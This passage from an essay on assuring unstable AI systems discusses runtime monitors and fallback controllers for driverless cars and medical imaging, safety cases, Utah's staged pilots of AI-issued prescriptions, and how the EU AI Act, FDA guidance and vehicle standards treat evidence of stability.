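The monitor is the weak point. It can't measure the distance to a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected. If it gets that distance from the same unstable network, one error disables both safeguards. A better design gives the monitor its own sensor and a rule that doesn't require identifying the object, such as braking for anything solid in the car's path. The car will then sometimes brake for a plastic bag, and Uber delayed its emergency braking because of false alarms like this.

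Switching can also create instability. If the network and the safe controller keep taking over from each other, the system may behave worse than it would under either alone. One remedy is to use a different threshold for switching each way. The car might switch to the safe controller at 43 metres and return to the network only when the road is clear for 60 metres.

In a hospital, the safe controller might be a conventional reconstruction, a standard scan or a second radiologist. A monitor could catch some errors by checking whether an AI-reconstructed image agrees with the scanner's measurements, but it would miss a false detail that lies in the kernel, because such a detail is fully consistent with those measurements. A standard scan is a convenient fallback only while the patient is still in the machine.

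### Arguing that the whole system is safe

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence that an outsider can check. For example, a driverless taxi company might claim that its cars are safe for pedestrians in Phoenix. For that to be true, the cars must detect pedestrians early enough, and label flips must be rare or harmless. The company could support the claim about detection with tests at different distances and in different light. A good safety case also lists its assumptions, such as that no two sensors share a fault, and the evidence that would show them to be wrong.

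A safety case is a good way to assess unstable AI because no single measurement can show whether a system is safe. Robust accuracy, repeat images, the monitor's stopping distance and crash statistics can each support a different part of the argument. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case can be unreliable because the people who write it want it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades. A company whose cars have driven millions of miles without incident could easily make the same mistake. An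 independent assessor helps, especially one who can run tests as well as read the file.

A safety case also goes out of date with each update or new scanner, so monitoring after release should test its assumptions directly. For example, a hospital could rerun a fixed set of altered images on every new version of a program and track how many cases the program flags or defers on each scanner.

### A staged release in Utah

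In October 2026, Utah began a small pilot of staged release in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to adults who have not seen a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after the AI has issued them for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

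If the reviewers find no errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. That would not be good enough for a program that could dismiss a cancer, though it may be for a mild skin cream.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different terms from the press reports. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. Hard stops are conditions that must block a prescription, such as pregnancy or severe acne. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and later check a monthly sample of at least 10%.

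The 95% threshold is much looser than requiring zero errors. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate could be about 10%. But two doctors may reasonably choose different creams, so a disagreement is not necessarily a mistake. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's own figure of more than 96% agreement in earlier real cases.

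Missed hard stops are more serious, and the early stages test them poorly. If one applicant in 20 has a condition that should block the prescription, a group of 100 will include only about five such applicants. An AI that catches all five could still miss up to 45% of such cases. Testers can cheaply add more cases by running hundreds of invented patients through the system before release, and the state says independent auditors will stress-test the hard stops.

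Sampling has a similar limit. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes ten of them wrong. A 10% sample will miss all ten about 35% of the time. The pilot also requires the company to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to approving every prescription.

The short list of treatments may be the most effective protection against instability. The AI can't prescribe anything outside it, so two photographs of the same face might lead to different creams but never to a dangerous pill. The hard stop for severe acne is more vulnerable to instability because it applies only above a score of 3.5 on a severity scale. If the score depends on the photograph, the same patient could score 3.6 in one picture and 3.4 in the next. The published safeguards include no test with repeat photographs, though one would be easy to add.

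Utah has learned from its other pilots, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires one company, Legion, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, each checked by a physician before it goes out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Another company, Doctronic, could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medications. This is a clear improvement, because a company could have a good overall record with hardly any cases of a particular drug.

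The Doctronic pilot also caused a dispute over who should judge the evidence. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement too late. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the safeguards were designed to replicate the normal standard of care and promised to involve the board more. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals.

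Responsibility for harm is clearer than with many AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service, and says that the state does not endorse the product. The agreement does not settle whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began, a question that Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised in ASCO AI in Oncology's report.

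### What current rules ask for

Most current rules ask makers to show that a system is safe, but few specify what evidence of stability would be enough.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their lives, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, and the article names adversarial examples. But it sets no perturbation size, permitted rate of conflicting answers or pass mark.

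The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components of products, such as software for robot-assisted surgery, among the high-risk uses. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the law lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle law, so Article 15 affects them only indirectly.

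Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing numbers. A maker that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. For now, a maker preparing for Article 15 has to choose its own tests.

In the United States, the FDA relies heavily on guidance, which is not binding. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a maker agree in advance which changes it will make to an AI device and how it will test them. This is a sensible way to handle updates and a natural place to include a fixed set of stability tests, though the maker proposes the tests. Broader draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device, including evidence on how repeatable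 its output is. The FDA has placed the final version among the lower-priority items on its agenda.

Rules for automated driving apply to the vehicle as a whole. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires an audit of the maker's safety work and tests on tracks and roads. Its benchmark for avoiding collisions is a competent and careful human driver, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. Under US federal law, carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls afterwards, although states such as California require permits for driverless cars. None of these rules limits how often a network's labels may flip.

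Two voluntary standards cover the software in more detail, but neither sets a pass mark for stability. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles from the choice of training data to monitoring on the road. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the AI, including robustness, and argue that the AI meets them. UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Koopman led, requires a full safety case for an autonomous vehicle and lists many hazards to consider.

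| Rule or standard | Evidence about stability | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Required in general terms, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests and pass marks, until standards exist |
| FDA guidance | Recommended | Much of the test plan, subject to FDA review |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Required for the vehicle's behaviour, not for its networks | How to test the networks |
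| ISO/PAS 8800 | Part of the safety argument, voluntary | Measures and targets |
| UL 4600 | Part of the safety case, voluntary | Measures and targets |

A regulator could require makers to publish their list of harmless changes, the share of answers that each one alters, and the pass mark they chose. Buyers could then compare products, which they can't do today. If the law set one number instead, it would not suit every sensor, since a perturbation of 4/255 means nothing for a radar. Makers might also train for that fixed test alone.

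### The price of asking for proof

Strict requirements can delay systems that would help people. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only postponed the problem. RAND makes a similar case for autonomous cars, using a model of the harm caused by waiting.

Suppose a country screens a million women a year, about 7,000 of whom have breast cancer. If AI raised the share of cancers found at screening by 6.7 percentage points, as it did in the Swedish MASAI trial, it would help find about 470 more at screening each year. A six-month delay in deployment would prevent about 235 of those earlier diagnoses. Requiring a certificate for every mammogram would prevent far more, because nobody can supply useful certificates for images of that size.

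This is a strong argument against demanding mathematical proof, but most of the requirements described here don't involve any. Developers can rerun the program on stored images with realistic noise added in days or weeks, often while a trial is still recruiting patients. A hospital can also give the program a limited role at first, as Sweden did by having a radiologist look at every mammogram, and let it decide more as evidence accumulates. Utah's policy office similarly asks for more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

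Staged release works less well where failures are rare and deadly. The early stages will probably end before such a failure occurs, and the people exposed to it later may not have agreed to take part. Counting label flips and testing on replayed recordings are most valuable in these cases, because they can reveal a weakness before it kills someone and would delay release only slightly.
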